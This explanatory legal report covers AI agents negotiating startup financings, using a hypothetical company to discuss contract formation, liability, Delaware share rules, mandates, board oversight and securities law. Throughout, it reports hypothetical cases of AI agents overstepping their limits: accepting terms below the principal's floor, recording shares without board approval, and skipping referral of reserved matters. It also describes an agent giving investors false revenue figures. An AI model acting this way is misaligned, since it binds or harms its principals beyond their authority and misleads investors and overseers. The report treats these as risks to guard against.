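**Intention to be bound.** American courts judge intention by a party's outward words and conduct. In *Leeds v. First Allied* (1986), the Delaware Court of Chancery asked whether a reasonable negotiator in the other party's position would have concluded that the two sides had agreed on everything they thought essential. Larkfield's private instruction doesn't count, since Harrow never saw it. "We accept", sent in reply to a complete document, looks like agreement. Under UETA, it doesn't matter that nobody at Larkfield was awake.

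**The non-binding clause.** Harrow's document describes the investment terms as non-binding, and accepting them does not change that. Harrow cannot demand shares at $4.00, and Larkfield's board would have to approve issuing them anyway. Larkfield is at risk, though, if Harrow has added a promise to negotiate in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court enforced such a promise in *SIGA* and later, in 2015, upheld an award of about $113 million, based on the profits PharmAthene would have made from the final deal. If a similar promise bound Larkfield, its founder could not safely insist on $36 million the next morning just because the AI agent should have held out for it.

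The exclusivity and confidentiality clauses are meant to bind, so the email could start the no-shop period. Much depends on whether the term sheet requires a signature. UETA defines an electronic signature broadly, as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A typed name can be enough, but a name that software adds to every outgoing message, including replies about meeting times, is weaker evidence of that intent. If the term sheet states that it takes effect only when both parties' authorised officers sign, Larkfield has a good argument that the email was not an acceptance.

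**Apparent authority.** A human negotiator acting as a legal agent can still bind the principal after exceeding private instructions, such as the secret limit here, if the other side reasonably believes that the negotiator has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The negotiator's own claim to have authority is not enough. Larkfield would have created that kind of belief if it had told Harrow, "Our AI agent handles the terms", or had honoured earlier concessions that the software made. Giving the program the founder's email signature comes close to doing so.

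Because software isn't a legal agent, a judge could apply apparent authority only by analogy. A judge could also skip the analogy, treat the email as Larkfield's own act, and ask only how it looked to Harrow. The two approaches will usually give the same answer, but they could differ if Harrow knew it was dealing with an AI agent. Under the agency approach, Larkfield can argue that few experienced investors would believe a program has power to commit a company to a financing, so Harrow should have asked. If the email is Larkfield's own statement, the program's power doesn't matter, though Harrow must still have read the statement reasonably. Under either approach, Harrow's case would be weaker if it knew of the limit.

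Larkfield's later conduct also matters, because a principal can ratify an unauthorised deal by words or by conduct. If the founder reads the email, says nothing, and lets Harrow spend three weeks on due diligence and run up a large legal bill, what the AI agent was allowed to do will matter much less.

**Mistake.** Larkfield might argue that it never meant to go below $36 million. *Quoine* weakens that argument, because Larkfield was right about the price in the document and wrong only in believing that its software would follow its instructions. US law is somewhat more favorable to Larkfield. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a party can avoid a contract because of its own mistake about a basic assumption if the mistake has a material effect on the exchange and the party does not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason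 to know of it, or enforcement must be unconscionable. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's error led a car dealer to advertise a Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and the California Supreme Court released the dealer even though the buyer had not known of the mistake.

That price was 32% too low. Larkfield's is 11% below its minimum, and $32 million is a believable valuation. A judge could also decide that a company that lets software negotiate unsupervised has accepted the risk that it negotiates badly. Larkfield would have a much stronger case if the AI agent had written, "Our minimum is $36 million, so we accept $32 million", because Harrow would then have seen that something was wrong. Its case would be stronger still if the agent had written $3.2 million, which any investor would take for a mistake.

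On these facts, Larkfield could probably refuse to sell at $4.00 a share, but it might well have to stop talking to other funds.

### Who pays if the email does damage

Suppose the no-shop does bind Larkfield, and another fund's offer at $40 million lapses while it is in force. Larkfield, rather than Harrow, bears that loss. It might try to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the AI agent or from the developer of the underlying model.

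A company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, though the airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. Air Canada refused his claim and argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded the customer about C$812 including interest and fees.

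*Moffatt* is well known but carries limited weight, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions bind no other court. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. It did not decide that a chatbot can make a new contract. For a company raising money, the case is most useful as a warning that an investor who relied on an AI agent's false answer could bring a similar claim without showing that the agent had authority to agree to anything.

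A vendor may itself be liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Moffatt* alongside *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). In *Mobley*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, whose AI software screened candidates, had acted as the employers' agent. On that theory, the legal agent is Workday itself, which can pay damages. But the claim rests on discrimination law and was brought by an outsider. Larkfield, as a customer, would have to start from its contract with the vendor.

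Software contracts between businesses commonly limit the vendor's total liability to the previous year's fees and exclude lost profits. If Larkfield pays $2,000 a month, it could recover at most $24,000 for a lost financing worth millions, and perhaps nothing, because the vendor will argue that losing a better offer is a lost profit. US courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, though Delaware courts won't let a party use one to protect itself from its own deliberate lies. Larkfield may have no contract with the model developer, which sold access to the vendor. The developer can also argue that its model produced a well-formed email and that the vendor or Larkfield decided to let the model send it.

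Insurance is also unlikely to cover the loss from a bad deal. General liability policies cover injuries and property damage, so they don't apply. Errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and directors' and officers' policies, which cover claims against managers, are more promising. But even these often exclude liabilities that the company took on by contract, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI by name. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for use in both those kinds of policy. Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A company should therefore read its policy exclusions before it lets an AI agent write to investors.

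Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness or a contract, and judges have begun to apply it to AI. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character.AI over the death of a teenage user. But product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. What US lawyers call the economic loss rule generally leaves purely financial loss, such as the loss from a poor share price, to contract law.

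The EU's new Product Liability Directive would not let a European company in Larkfield's position recover the cost of a bad term sheet either, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover pure economic loss. The directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale.

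Public authorities may put more pressure on developers than companies like Larkfield can. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ruling could help define how careful a developer must be, but Larkfield would still bear its own loss.

### Anthropic's warning to its own investors

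Anthropic, one of the largest model developers, has told investors that it is uncertain when, and whether, an AI agent's action can legally bind the person or organisation that deployed it, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The article draws on Reuters, which saw the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing in late September 2026, before the company made it public. According to the article, Anthropic also said that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what autonomous AI agents do, and that the law has not settled whether an AI agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else.

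The Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), adds that Anthropic could face claims from customers as well as users. The public version of the prospectus is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. The company had filed Amendment No. 3 by 17 November, so the current wording may differ from what Reuters saw.

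The statement is poor evidence that US courts would refuse to enforce a contract merely because an AI agent made it. A company selling shares has a strong reason to list anything that might go wrong, because investors can sue over a risk it left out. UETA also strongly suggests that courts would not refuse on that ground. The word "when" is fairer, because nobody can yet say with confidence when an investor should doubt an AI agent's authority, or whose knowledge counts if there has been a mistake.

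The remark about caps deserves more attention because it comes from the party they protect. If the caps failed, some of Larkfield's loss could pass to the developer, and insurance might not cover the largest claims. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing warns that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and that it discloses unlimited indemnities (promises to cover other people's losses).

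Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, rejected the idea of AI agents that "break loose" by themselves. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, then asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result that nobody foresaw. In contract law the user usually is, because a party owes what it promised whether or not it was careless. Ferguson's question is more relevant to accidents and crimes, where liability normally depends on fault.

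### Proposals for changing the law

Some lawyers would treat AI agents as legal agents without making them persons. Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed a version of this in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Judges could then apply the settled rules on apparent authority, ratification and imputed knowledge, which would close the gap that *Quoine* leaves when only the software detected a mistake. The objection is that agency law also relies on the legal agent having something to lose. A human who claims authority he doesn't have can be personally liable to the person he misled, but software has no assets to pay with. Giving it assets would mean giving it legal personality, a much larger change. Judges could instead borrow only the rules that concern the principal, which would cover most of what Larkfield and Harrow need.

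UNCITRAL's optional article would help Larkfield in a different way, by stopping Harrow from relying on an action by the AI agent that Harrow recognised as unexpected. Companies could try to use the article selectively, disowning only the unexpected actions that turned out badly for them. The article guards against this by also requiring that the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the action was unexpected. A bigger difficulty is deciding what a company could not reasonably have expected. Blycha and colleagues argue, in the context of negligence, that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions make such behaviour foreseeable. If judges took the same view of contracts, a company could almost never call its AI agent's conduct unexpected, and the article would protect very few companies.

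Blycha and colleagues want to attach authority to an AI agent before it acts. Existing technical systems can show that an agent exists and that someone gave it access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted it authority. Under their proposal, a register would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies, and software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it took them. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority.

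For Larkfield, the register would solve only part of the problem. Harrow knew whose AI agent it was dealing with, but not what the agent was allowed to accept. If Larkfield published its $36 million floor, every investor would offer exactly that. A register entry could still state that the AI agent may discuss terms but never accept them, which would not reveal the floor. Blycha and colleagues raise some drawbacks themselves: people can stay outside the framework, somebody has to draft the terms well, and the system still needs empirical testing.

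They also describe strict liability as an open question. Under it, whoever deploys an AI agent would pay for the harm it causes, even without fault. This is attractive because the victim wouldn't have to work out which of three companies caused the error. But they are concerned that firms would stop using AI agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Strict liability would change little between Larkfield and Harrow, because contract liability is already strict. It would matter more to outsiders who never agreed to deal with an AI agent.

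The parties can protect themselves without any of these reforms. The majority in *Quoine* stressed that the traders could have bargained for a right to review their programs' deals, and under UNCITRAL's rules a procedure agreed by the parties takes priority over the default rule on attribution. Larkfield could state in its first message to each fund that no reply from the AI agent counts as acceptance until the chief executive signs. It should put this in the message itself rather than rely on a website notice. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that nothing in its contract documents gave it that right.

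## Setting what the AI agent may agree to

Larkfield must decide what its AI agent may agree to before it can tell investors. Company law settles part of this, because the board and the shareholders must approve the round regardless of what the agent has written to a fund. The company must settle the rest in a mandate, a written statement of what the agent may do, within what limits and for how long.

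### What Delaware law leaves to people

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law (*Directors and Officers*) puts a company's business under the management or direction of a board. Every director must be a "natural person", meaning a human, and only directors can sit on the board's committees. An AI agent therefore can't cast a director's vote or count towards a quorum. Section 142, on officers, doesn't use the words "natural person", but it implies that a "person" holds each office. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, notes that the law generally requires a company's organs, whose acts count as the company's own, to be human officials or collective bodies such as the board.

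The board also controls the sale of shares. Under section 152 of *Stock and Dividends* in the Delaware Code, the board decides what the company will accept for them, and its resolution sets the number, timing and price. Section 153 forbids a price below par value, a nominal amount that startups usually set at a fraction of a cent. Section 157 requires similar approval for options and other rights to buy shares. An AI agent could easily promise such a right in an email, for instance by telling a fund it can buy a tenth of the next round.

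In *Grimes v. Alteon, Inc* (2002), a shareholder said that Alteon's chief executive had orally made him the same promise, agreeing to sell him 10% of a future private offering. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement because the board had never approved it and nobody had put it in writing. The court called the lack of board approval the "fatal defect". The legislature has since dropped section 157's requirement of a written instrument, but the board must still approve. Larkfield's AI agent, like a chief executive, therefore can't commit the company to selling a tenth of the next round without board approval. The disappointed fund might still sue over a broken no-shop or a false statement, because those claims don't require a right to shares.

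To issue preferred stock, the company must also state the stock's special rights in its certificate of incorporation, or in a board resolution if the certificate expressly lets the board set them (section 151). Larkfield's certificate doesn't, so Larkfield must amend it under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then vote for it. A class of shares also votes separately if the amendment would change the authorised number of its shares or harm its rights, though the certificate can remove the separate vote on numbers. Larkfield's founder holds 6,000,000 of the 8,000,000 shares, which is enough to approve the amendment alone this time. In a later round, the new investors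 could have a separate class vote.

Under section 147, when the statute expressly requires the board to approve a document, the board may approve it in final or "substantially final form". According to the official synopsis of the 2024 bill that added this section, a document is substantially final if it contains all the material terms or the board can determine them from other information it has. Larkfield's lawyers can therefore correct a typing error in the charter amendment after the vote. But if the AI agent concedes a larger liquidation preference after the board approves a draft, nobody has approved the new preference. The board would have to consider the amendment again, and so would the shareholders if they had already voted.

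### Can the board delegate a share issue to software?

For a long time only the board or one of its committees could issue stock. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *2022 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2022) explains how this changed. In 2001 the legislature let officers allocate options. In 2013 and 2015 it let boards delegate the issuing of stock within broad limits, mainly to remove doubts about "at-the-market" programs, in which a listed company gradually sells new shares at the going price. The 2022 amendments brought stock and options under similar rules. The firm's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) describes the latest changes, which affect sections 242, 275 and 312 but not the delegation rules.

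Under section 152(b), the board may delegate to "a person or body" the authority to issue stock. Its resolution must fix the maximum number of shares, the period for issuing them and the minimum price, and the delegate can't issue shares to itself. Suppose Larkfield's board allows at most 2,500,000 new shares, at $4.00 or more each, over 90 days. If all the shares sold at the minimum price, Larkfield would raise $10 million and the investors would own 23.8% of the company, the same as under Harrow's offer at $32 million.

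No court appears to have decided whether the "person or body" could be the AI agent itself, but the wording suggests it could not. In the Delaware Code's *Interpretation of Statutes*, "person" includes companies, firms and partnerships as well as individuals, but the list does not mention software. The word "include" may leave the list open, and the Code does not define "body". But undefined words take their common meaning, and a body that makes decisions is ordinarily a group of people. The ban on issuing shares to oneself also makes most sense for a delegate that could own shares. Practitioners read the phrase in the same way. Morris Nichols' *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law in 2022* gives an officer as its example, and Business Law Today's *2022 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* refers to "an individual or entity".

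Larkfield would gain little by testing this, and if it guessed wrong, the new shares might be invalid. The board can instead name the chief executive as its delegate and have the AI agent prepare the chief executive's decisions.

A resolution can also use a formula. Section 152(c) lets it depend on "facts ascertainable outside the resolution", provided it clearly states how those facts will operate. The synopsis in the Delaware General Assembly's *Delaware SB273* (2022) gives the example of an average trading price over a period. According to the synopsis, a board approving a particular transaction may also leave some terms to an expert, whose findings might change the number of shares.

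Larkfield's board could use this to hold an auction. It would approve the contracts and the charter amendment, then resolve to sell 2,000,000 shares on a fixed date to the fund with the highest written bid for all of them, as long as the bid was at least $4.00 a share. The AI agent could invite the bids, collect them and report the winner. The board would still have made the decision, because anyone with the bids could work out the buyer and the price.

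A resolution to sell "at whatever price of $4.00 or more the AI agent negotiates" is much riskier, because a formula is a safe substitute for delegation only when it leaves the software nothing to negotiate. A court would probably resist the argument that the AI agent's agreement with a fund is one of the "facts" a formula may use, even though "facts" include the occurrence of any event. Accepting that argument would let a formula do what section 152(b) allows only by delegation to a person or body. It could also give software more freedom than an officer, since section 152(c) forbids delegates to determine their own maximum number of shares, period or minimum price, and an AI agent that wasn't legally a delegate would escape that ban.

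Neither method lets the AI agent choose the rights attached to preferred stock. Section 152(b) covers the number of shares, the timing and the price, while the liquidation preference belongs in the certificate.

### Repairing an issue that nobody approved

A company that skips these steps may sell shares that don't legally exist, so an investor could pay in full and own no stock. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Void or Voidable* (2008) describes leading cases in which the Delaware Supreme Court treated stock as invalid unless the company had followed the formalities for issuing it.

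Under sections 204 and 205, a failure of authorisation alone no longer makes stock void if the company ratifies the issue or the Court of Chancery validates it (Delaware Code, *Ratification of defective corporate acts and stock*, 2024). Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024) sets out the procedure. The board passes a resolution that identifies the shares, the date and the missing approval. If the original issue needed a shareholder vote, the ratification normally needs one too, on at least 20 days' notice. The company may also have to file a certificate of validation with the state. Anyone who wants to challenge the ratification has 120 days to do so.

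Suppose Larkfield's AI agent uses its access to the online share register to record 2,000,000 new shares for a fund before the board has voted. The directors can ratify the deal if they like it, but the fund may still have a remedy if they don't. Section 205 of the Delaware Code lets a holder of "putative stock", meaning shares of doubtful validity, ask the court to rule on whether the shares are valid. According to Faegre Drinker, the court considers whether the company believed in good faith that it had followed the rules, whether it treated the act as valid, and who would suffer if the court refused to validate it. Larkfield would struggle to deny that the shares existed after three months of spending the fund's $10 million.

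A company can use section 204 to fix an approval that it forgot, but in *Nguyen v. View* (2017), the Court of Chancery held that a company could not use it to ratify a financing that its majority shareholder had deliberately refused to approve. Larkfield should therefore record its refusals as carefully as its approvals.

### UK companies

UK law also keeps software off the board, though less directly. Under the Companies Act 2006, at least one director must be a natural person, and other directors can be companies, but software is neither. The directors of a private company with one class of shares can usually issue more of that class without asking the shareholders. Preferred shares would be a second class, so the directors need authority from the articles (the company's internal rules) or a shareholder resolution. That authority must state the maximum amount of shares and expire within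 five years, but unlike a Delaware delegation, it need not set a minimum price. When the company sells new shares for cash, existing shareholders normally have the right to buy them first, unless the company has validly excluded that right.

The UK's standard articles for private companies let directors delegate their powers to "such person or committee" as they think fit, which raises the same question about software as in Delaware. Mistakes have different consequences in the UK, however, where if directors issue shares without the required authority, the issue is still valid, but a director who knowingly allowed it commits an offence.

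### Writing the mandate

Larkfield needs both a board resolution and a mandate. The resolution gives the chief executive legal power to sell shares, and the mandate sets out how the AI agent may help. The mandate can be stricter than the resolution. For example, the board might permit sales at prices as low as $4.00 a share, while the chief executive tells the AI agent to propose nothing below $4.50, the price at a $36 million valuation. If no fund will pay $4.50, the chief executive can lower the agent's minimum to $4.00 without another board vote.

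A mandate for Larkfield might look like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted acts | Write to funds on an approved list; answer from approved documents; compare offers; send non-binding proposals within the limits |
| Numerical limits | At least $4.00 a share; at most 2,500,000 new shares; at most $10 million raised; existing holders keep at least 76% of the company, fully diluted |
| Reserved matters | Accepting a term sheet; exclusivity; board seats; vetoes; any change to the standard preference or anti-dilution terms; promises about future rounds; signing |
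| Expiry | 90 days after the board's resolution, with every open proposal lapsing by then |
| Withdrawal | The chief executive or any director may stop the AI agent at once |
| Notice to investors | A statement in the first message to each fund of what the AI agent cannot do |

The limits on money and ownership rule out deals that the price and share limits would allow. At $5.00 a share, selling 2,500,000 shares would raise $12.5 million, which is more than Larkfield wants to raise. The ownership limit accounts for shares set aside for future employees. A $10 million offer at $40 million pre-money that includes a new 10% pool comes to $4.375 a share and about 2,286,000 shares. This meets both the price and share limits but leaves existing holders with only 70% of the company. Without a new pool, they would keep 76.2% even at the $4.00 minimum.

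The expiry date needs to cover anything the AI agent has left open. Otherwise, a proposal sent on day 89 and held open for two weeks would outlast the mandate. The permitted period for issuing shares also has to leave time for closing. If Larkfield agrees terms on day 80 and the lawyers need four weeks to close, the chief executive's delegated power will run out before the sale, and the board will have to extend it or approve the sale itself.

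To withdraw the mandate, Larkfield should change the AI agent's instructions and cut its access to the email account. The chief executive should then tell every fund that has dealt with the AI agent that the mandate has ended. A fund that hasn't been told may reasonably still believe that the AI agent can discuss terms, and that belief can matter in a later dispute over whether an unauthorised acceptance binds the company.

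The notice could read: "This AI agent can discuss terms but cannot accept them, grant exclusivity or promise rights in our shares. Only a document signed by our chief executive can bind Larkfield." A shareholder agreement might require other approvals, which the notice should mention if they affect the deal. The notice shouldn't reveal the minimum price. Larkfield could accidentally disclose it through the board's minutes, which investors routinely request during due diligence. If the AI agent runs the data room, Larkfield should not give it access to the resolution until the parties have agreed a price.

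### Why a minimum price is not enough

Suppose two funds each offer Larkfield $10 million.

Offer A values the company at $40 million before the investment and includes a "1x non-participating" liquidation preference. "1x" means the preference equals the amount invested. "Non-participating" means the investors take their money back or their percentage of the sale price, but not both.

Offer B values the company at $48 million, 20% more, but its 1x preference is "participating", which means the investors first take back their $10 million and then take their percentage of what is left.

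Both offers meet the price and share limits, and B looks better on each:

- Offer A: $5.00 a share; 2,000,000 new shares; 20% of the company
- Offer B: $48,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000 = $6.00 a share; about 1,667,000 new shares; 17.2% of the company

Now suppose a buyer pays $60 million for Larkfield, which has no debts or other preferred stock. Under A, the investors prefer 20% of $60 million to their money back, so they receive $12 million. Under B, they receive

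$10 million + 17.2% × ($60 million − $10 million) ≈ $18.6 million

The existing holders get $48 million under A and about $41.4 million under B. The higher valuation has cost them $6.6 million.

The better choice depends on how much the company eventually sells for:

| Sale price | Investors receive under A | Investors receive under B |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $10.0 million | $13.4 million |
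| $60 million | $12.0 million | $18.6 million |
| $300 million | $60.0 million | $60.0 million |
| $500 million | $100.0 million | $94.5 million |

If Larkfield sells for less than $300 million, A leaves more for the existing holders, except in a sale for $10 million or less, when the investors take everything under either offer. Above $300 million, B is better for the existing holders. B may also be better if Larkfield lists its shares on a stock exchange, because preferred stock usually converts into common stock at that point and the investors lose the extra payment. A founder who is confident of a very large sale could sensibly choose B. But an AI agent told to get the highest valuation would choose B whatever the founder expected.

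Larkfield can reduce this problem by setting minimum amounts that existing holders would receive. For example, it could require at least $20 million for them in a $30 million sale and at least $45 million in a $60 million sale. Offer A meets both minimums, while B meets neither. Larkfield needs to check more than one sale price because an offer can pass at one and fail at another. If an investor asked for a non-participating preference of 1.4 times the investment at A's valuation, existing holders would receive $46 million in the larger sale, which passes, but only $16 million in the smaller one. Investors do ask for such terms. An opinion published by Delaware Courts describes a preference of 1.4 times the purchase price, together with a board seat and a veto over changes to the investors' rights.

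A calculation like this can screen offers, but it can't measure the value of control. Suppose Larkfield has three directors and the founder chooses two of them. If the AI agent gives investors two more seats, the founder's choices become a minority on a board of five. A veto over new share issues would let one investor block the next round, even at a good price. It makes sense to reserve decisions about board seats and vetoes for people, because how much they harm the company depends on disputes that nobody can yet foresee.

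Anti-dilution terms protect investors if the company later sells shares for less than they paid, by letting each preferred share convert into more common shares. The formula matters a great deal. Suppose Larkfield accepts Offer A and later sells 1,000,000 shares at $2.50. Under a "full ratchet", the investors' conversion price falls from $5.00 to $2.50, so their 2,000,000 preferred shares convert into 4,000,000 common shares. The more usual "weighted average" formula takes account of how small the cheap sale was:

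$5.00 × (10,000,000 + 500,000) ÷ (10,000,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ $4.77

The 500,000 is the number of shares the same $2.5 million would have bought at $5.00. At the new price, the investors' shares convert into about 2,095,000 common shares. The two formulas differ by about 1.9 million shares, and this difference doesn't affect the price the AI agent reports to the founder.

Exclusivity needs its own limit because it can bind Larkfield as soon as somebody accepts the term sheet. The chief executive might accept 30 days of exclusivity for a fund that has nearly finished its checks but refuse 60 days for one that has barely started. The AI agent can report how far each fund has got with its checks and leave the decision to the chief executive.

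### Supervising the AI agent

Directors remain responsible even when the mandate is good. Business Law Today cites *Canal Capital v. French* (1992), in which the Court of Chancery said that directors may not delegate duties "at the heart" of managing the company. Choosing between Offers A and B seems close to such a duty, since the answer depends on what the company is likely to become. The directors may still use software to help them choose. *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025) argues that a board can let AI shape a decision without abdicating its authority, even if it can't inspect how the AI works, but that the directors must take full ownership of the result.

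Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. According to an article on Mondaq, AI doesn't fit this scheme well because it isn't a "person". Larkfield's directors would have a stronger claim to this protection if the finance chief checked the AI agent's comparison of the offers and presented it as the finance chief's own report. Their claim to good faith would be weaker if they knew the finance chief had forwarded it unread.

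Directors also have a duty of oversight, named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision. They can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore the risks reported through it. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI doesn't change this standard. Shareholders must still prove bad faith, and a software mistake isn't enough. Matera expects AI to change the evidence, with courts looking at whether directors understood what the AI system did, reviewed its performance and gave staff a way to report problems. The Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that officers have the same duty within their own areas.

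This is still a prediction. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim over AI risk. Petrin also finds that judges have given almost no specific guidance on directors' duties concerning AI.

The duty probably applies more strongly to what the AI agent tells investors than to the price it gets. Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable under *Caremark* for ordinary business risks, which usually include selling shares too cheaply. Giving investors false revenue figures, however, can break securities law. If a fund tells Larkfield that the AI agent has overstated its revenue and the chief executive leaves it running unchanged, a shareholder could argue that the chief executive consciously ignored a warning.

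Delaware lets a company's certificate exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Since 2022 it has allowed a similar exemption for senior officers. Richards, Layton & Finger explain that the officers' exemption doesn't cover claims by the company itself or by shareholders on its behalf. A chief executive who was grossly negligent in letting an AI agent give away valuable terms could therefore have to compensate Larkfield, while the outside directors who failed to notice might be exempt.

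Oxford Law Blogs (2026) recommends making a manager clearly responsible for an AI monitoring system, with regular reports to the board, periodic reviews and a way to raise problems. At a company of Larkfield's size, the chief executive could send the board a one-page weekly report listing the funds contacted, the proposals still open, any message that broke a limit and every matter the AI agent referred to a person. If the agent referred nothing, the directors should ask why. Matera warns that a fall in alerts can mean that a monitoring system has stopped working, and an AI agent that has negotiated with twenty funds without referring a single reserved matter has probably missed some.

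## Letting an AI agent speak to investors

A notice that the AI agent cannot accept terms protects Larkfield from an unwanted contract, but not from securities law. If the AI agent sends even one email to the wrong people, Larkfield can lose its right to sell the shares privately. If even one email contains a false statement, investors who believed it may demand their money back.

### Strangers on the mailing list

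Registering an offer of shares with the SEC is slow and expensive, so startups normally rely on the exemption in Rule 506 of *Regulation D* (published in the eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations). Startups can qualify for this exemption in two ways.

Under Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from accredited investors and up to 35 others who understand the risks. An individual is accredited with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, or an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years. Most venture funds qualify through their assets. In return, neither the company nor anyone acting for it may use general solicitation, including in messages sent by Larkfield's AI agent. General solicitation means offering securities to people with whom the seller has no prior relationship, for example by public advertising.

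Rule 506(c) allows general solicitation, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify this.

Suppose Larkfield's AI agent writes to 130 investors. The founder knew 70 of them before the round, existing investors introduced 35 more after it began, and the AI agent found the last 25 in a database.

The 70 are the safest. A company can rebut a charge of general solicitation by showing a "pre-existing, substantive relationship" with each recipient. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *General Solicitation and General Advertising* (2021), a relationship is pre-existing if it began before the offering, and substantive if the company knows enough about the investor to judge whether they are accredited or sophisticated. Wiggin and Dana's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on General Solicitations* adds that a completed questionnaire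 is not enough on its own, so an exchange of business cards is unlikely to be enough either.

The 35 introductions came too late to establish pre-existing relationships, but such a relationship is only one way to show that there was no general solicitation. Mayer Brown's *General Solicitation* (2019) lists the other factors SEC staff consider: the number of recipients, their connection to the company, their financial sophistication and the form of the message. Most of these factors weigh against finding general solicitation when a trusted contact introduces a company to a professional fund.

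Emailing the 25 strangers puts the exemption at risk. The D&O Diary (2016) reports that SEC staff object to "impersonal, non-selective" solicitation over the internet, as they already did to mass mailings and cold calls. Larkfield could reply that its AI agent chose funds active in its industry and wrote each a different email. That is a reasonable argument for 25 professional funds, but the same software could personalise 2,000 emails, and the SEC may give little weight to personalisation that takes no effort.

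If Larkfield loses the argument, it can't rely on Regulation D's allowance for some minor breaches, because Rule 508 treats general solicitation as significant to the whole offering. Unless another exemption applies, section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act then gives every buyer, including the founder's old contacts and not just the 25, a year to demand a refund with interest. Investors who had put in $10 million could wait to see how the business did before deciding whether to keep the shares.

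Larkfield could leave the strangers out, or get to know them before a later round. McGuireWoods (2015) explains that no fixed waiting period applies, though The D&O Diary notes that SEC staff think it is difficult, if possible at all, for an ordinary company to build such relationships without a broker. An AI agent could ask a fund about its experience and investments months before any offer. It is unknown whether the SEC would accept a relationship conducted only by software, so the founder should at least call the fund.

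Rule 506(c) is the simpler choice for a company that wants to reach strangers. It also suits a public investor chatbot, since Wiggin and Dana explain that an offer on an unrestricted website is general solicitation. The same reasoning applies to a press release like Lyzr's in Journal of Cyber Policy, which invited "interested parties" to contact the company's AI agent about an open round. A company can switch from 506(b) to 506(c) during a round, but it can't easily switch back after it has advertised.

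These rules may soon change. The Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act* describes a bill that would exempt some "demo days", events at which startups present to investors, from the limits on solicitation. The exemption would not cover an email campaign. The SEC also planned to propose changes to its private offering rules by October 2026.

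### Verifying the buyers

Rule 506, published in the eCFR as *Exemption for limited offers and sales*, lists several acceptable ways to check individual investors. The company can review two years of tax forms, or recent bank statements together with a credit report. It can also accept a letter from a broker, investment adviser, lawyer or accountant who has checked the investor within the past three months.

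Cahill's *SEC Staff Issues No Action Letter Addressing Accredited Investor Status Verification* (2025) reports that SEC staff accepted an easier way to verify that investors are accredited, in a letter to the law firm Latham & Watkins on 12 March 2025. The company sets a high minimum investment, which is $200,000 for an individual and $1 million for an entity, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Issues No-Action Letter Clarifying Accredited Investor Verification Under Rule 506(c)*. Securities Law Blog adds that buyers must state in writing that they are accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum investment. The company must have no actual knowledge that either statement is false.

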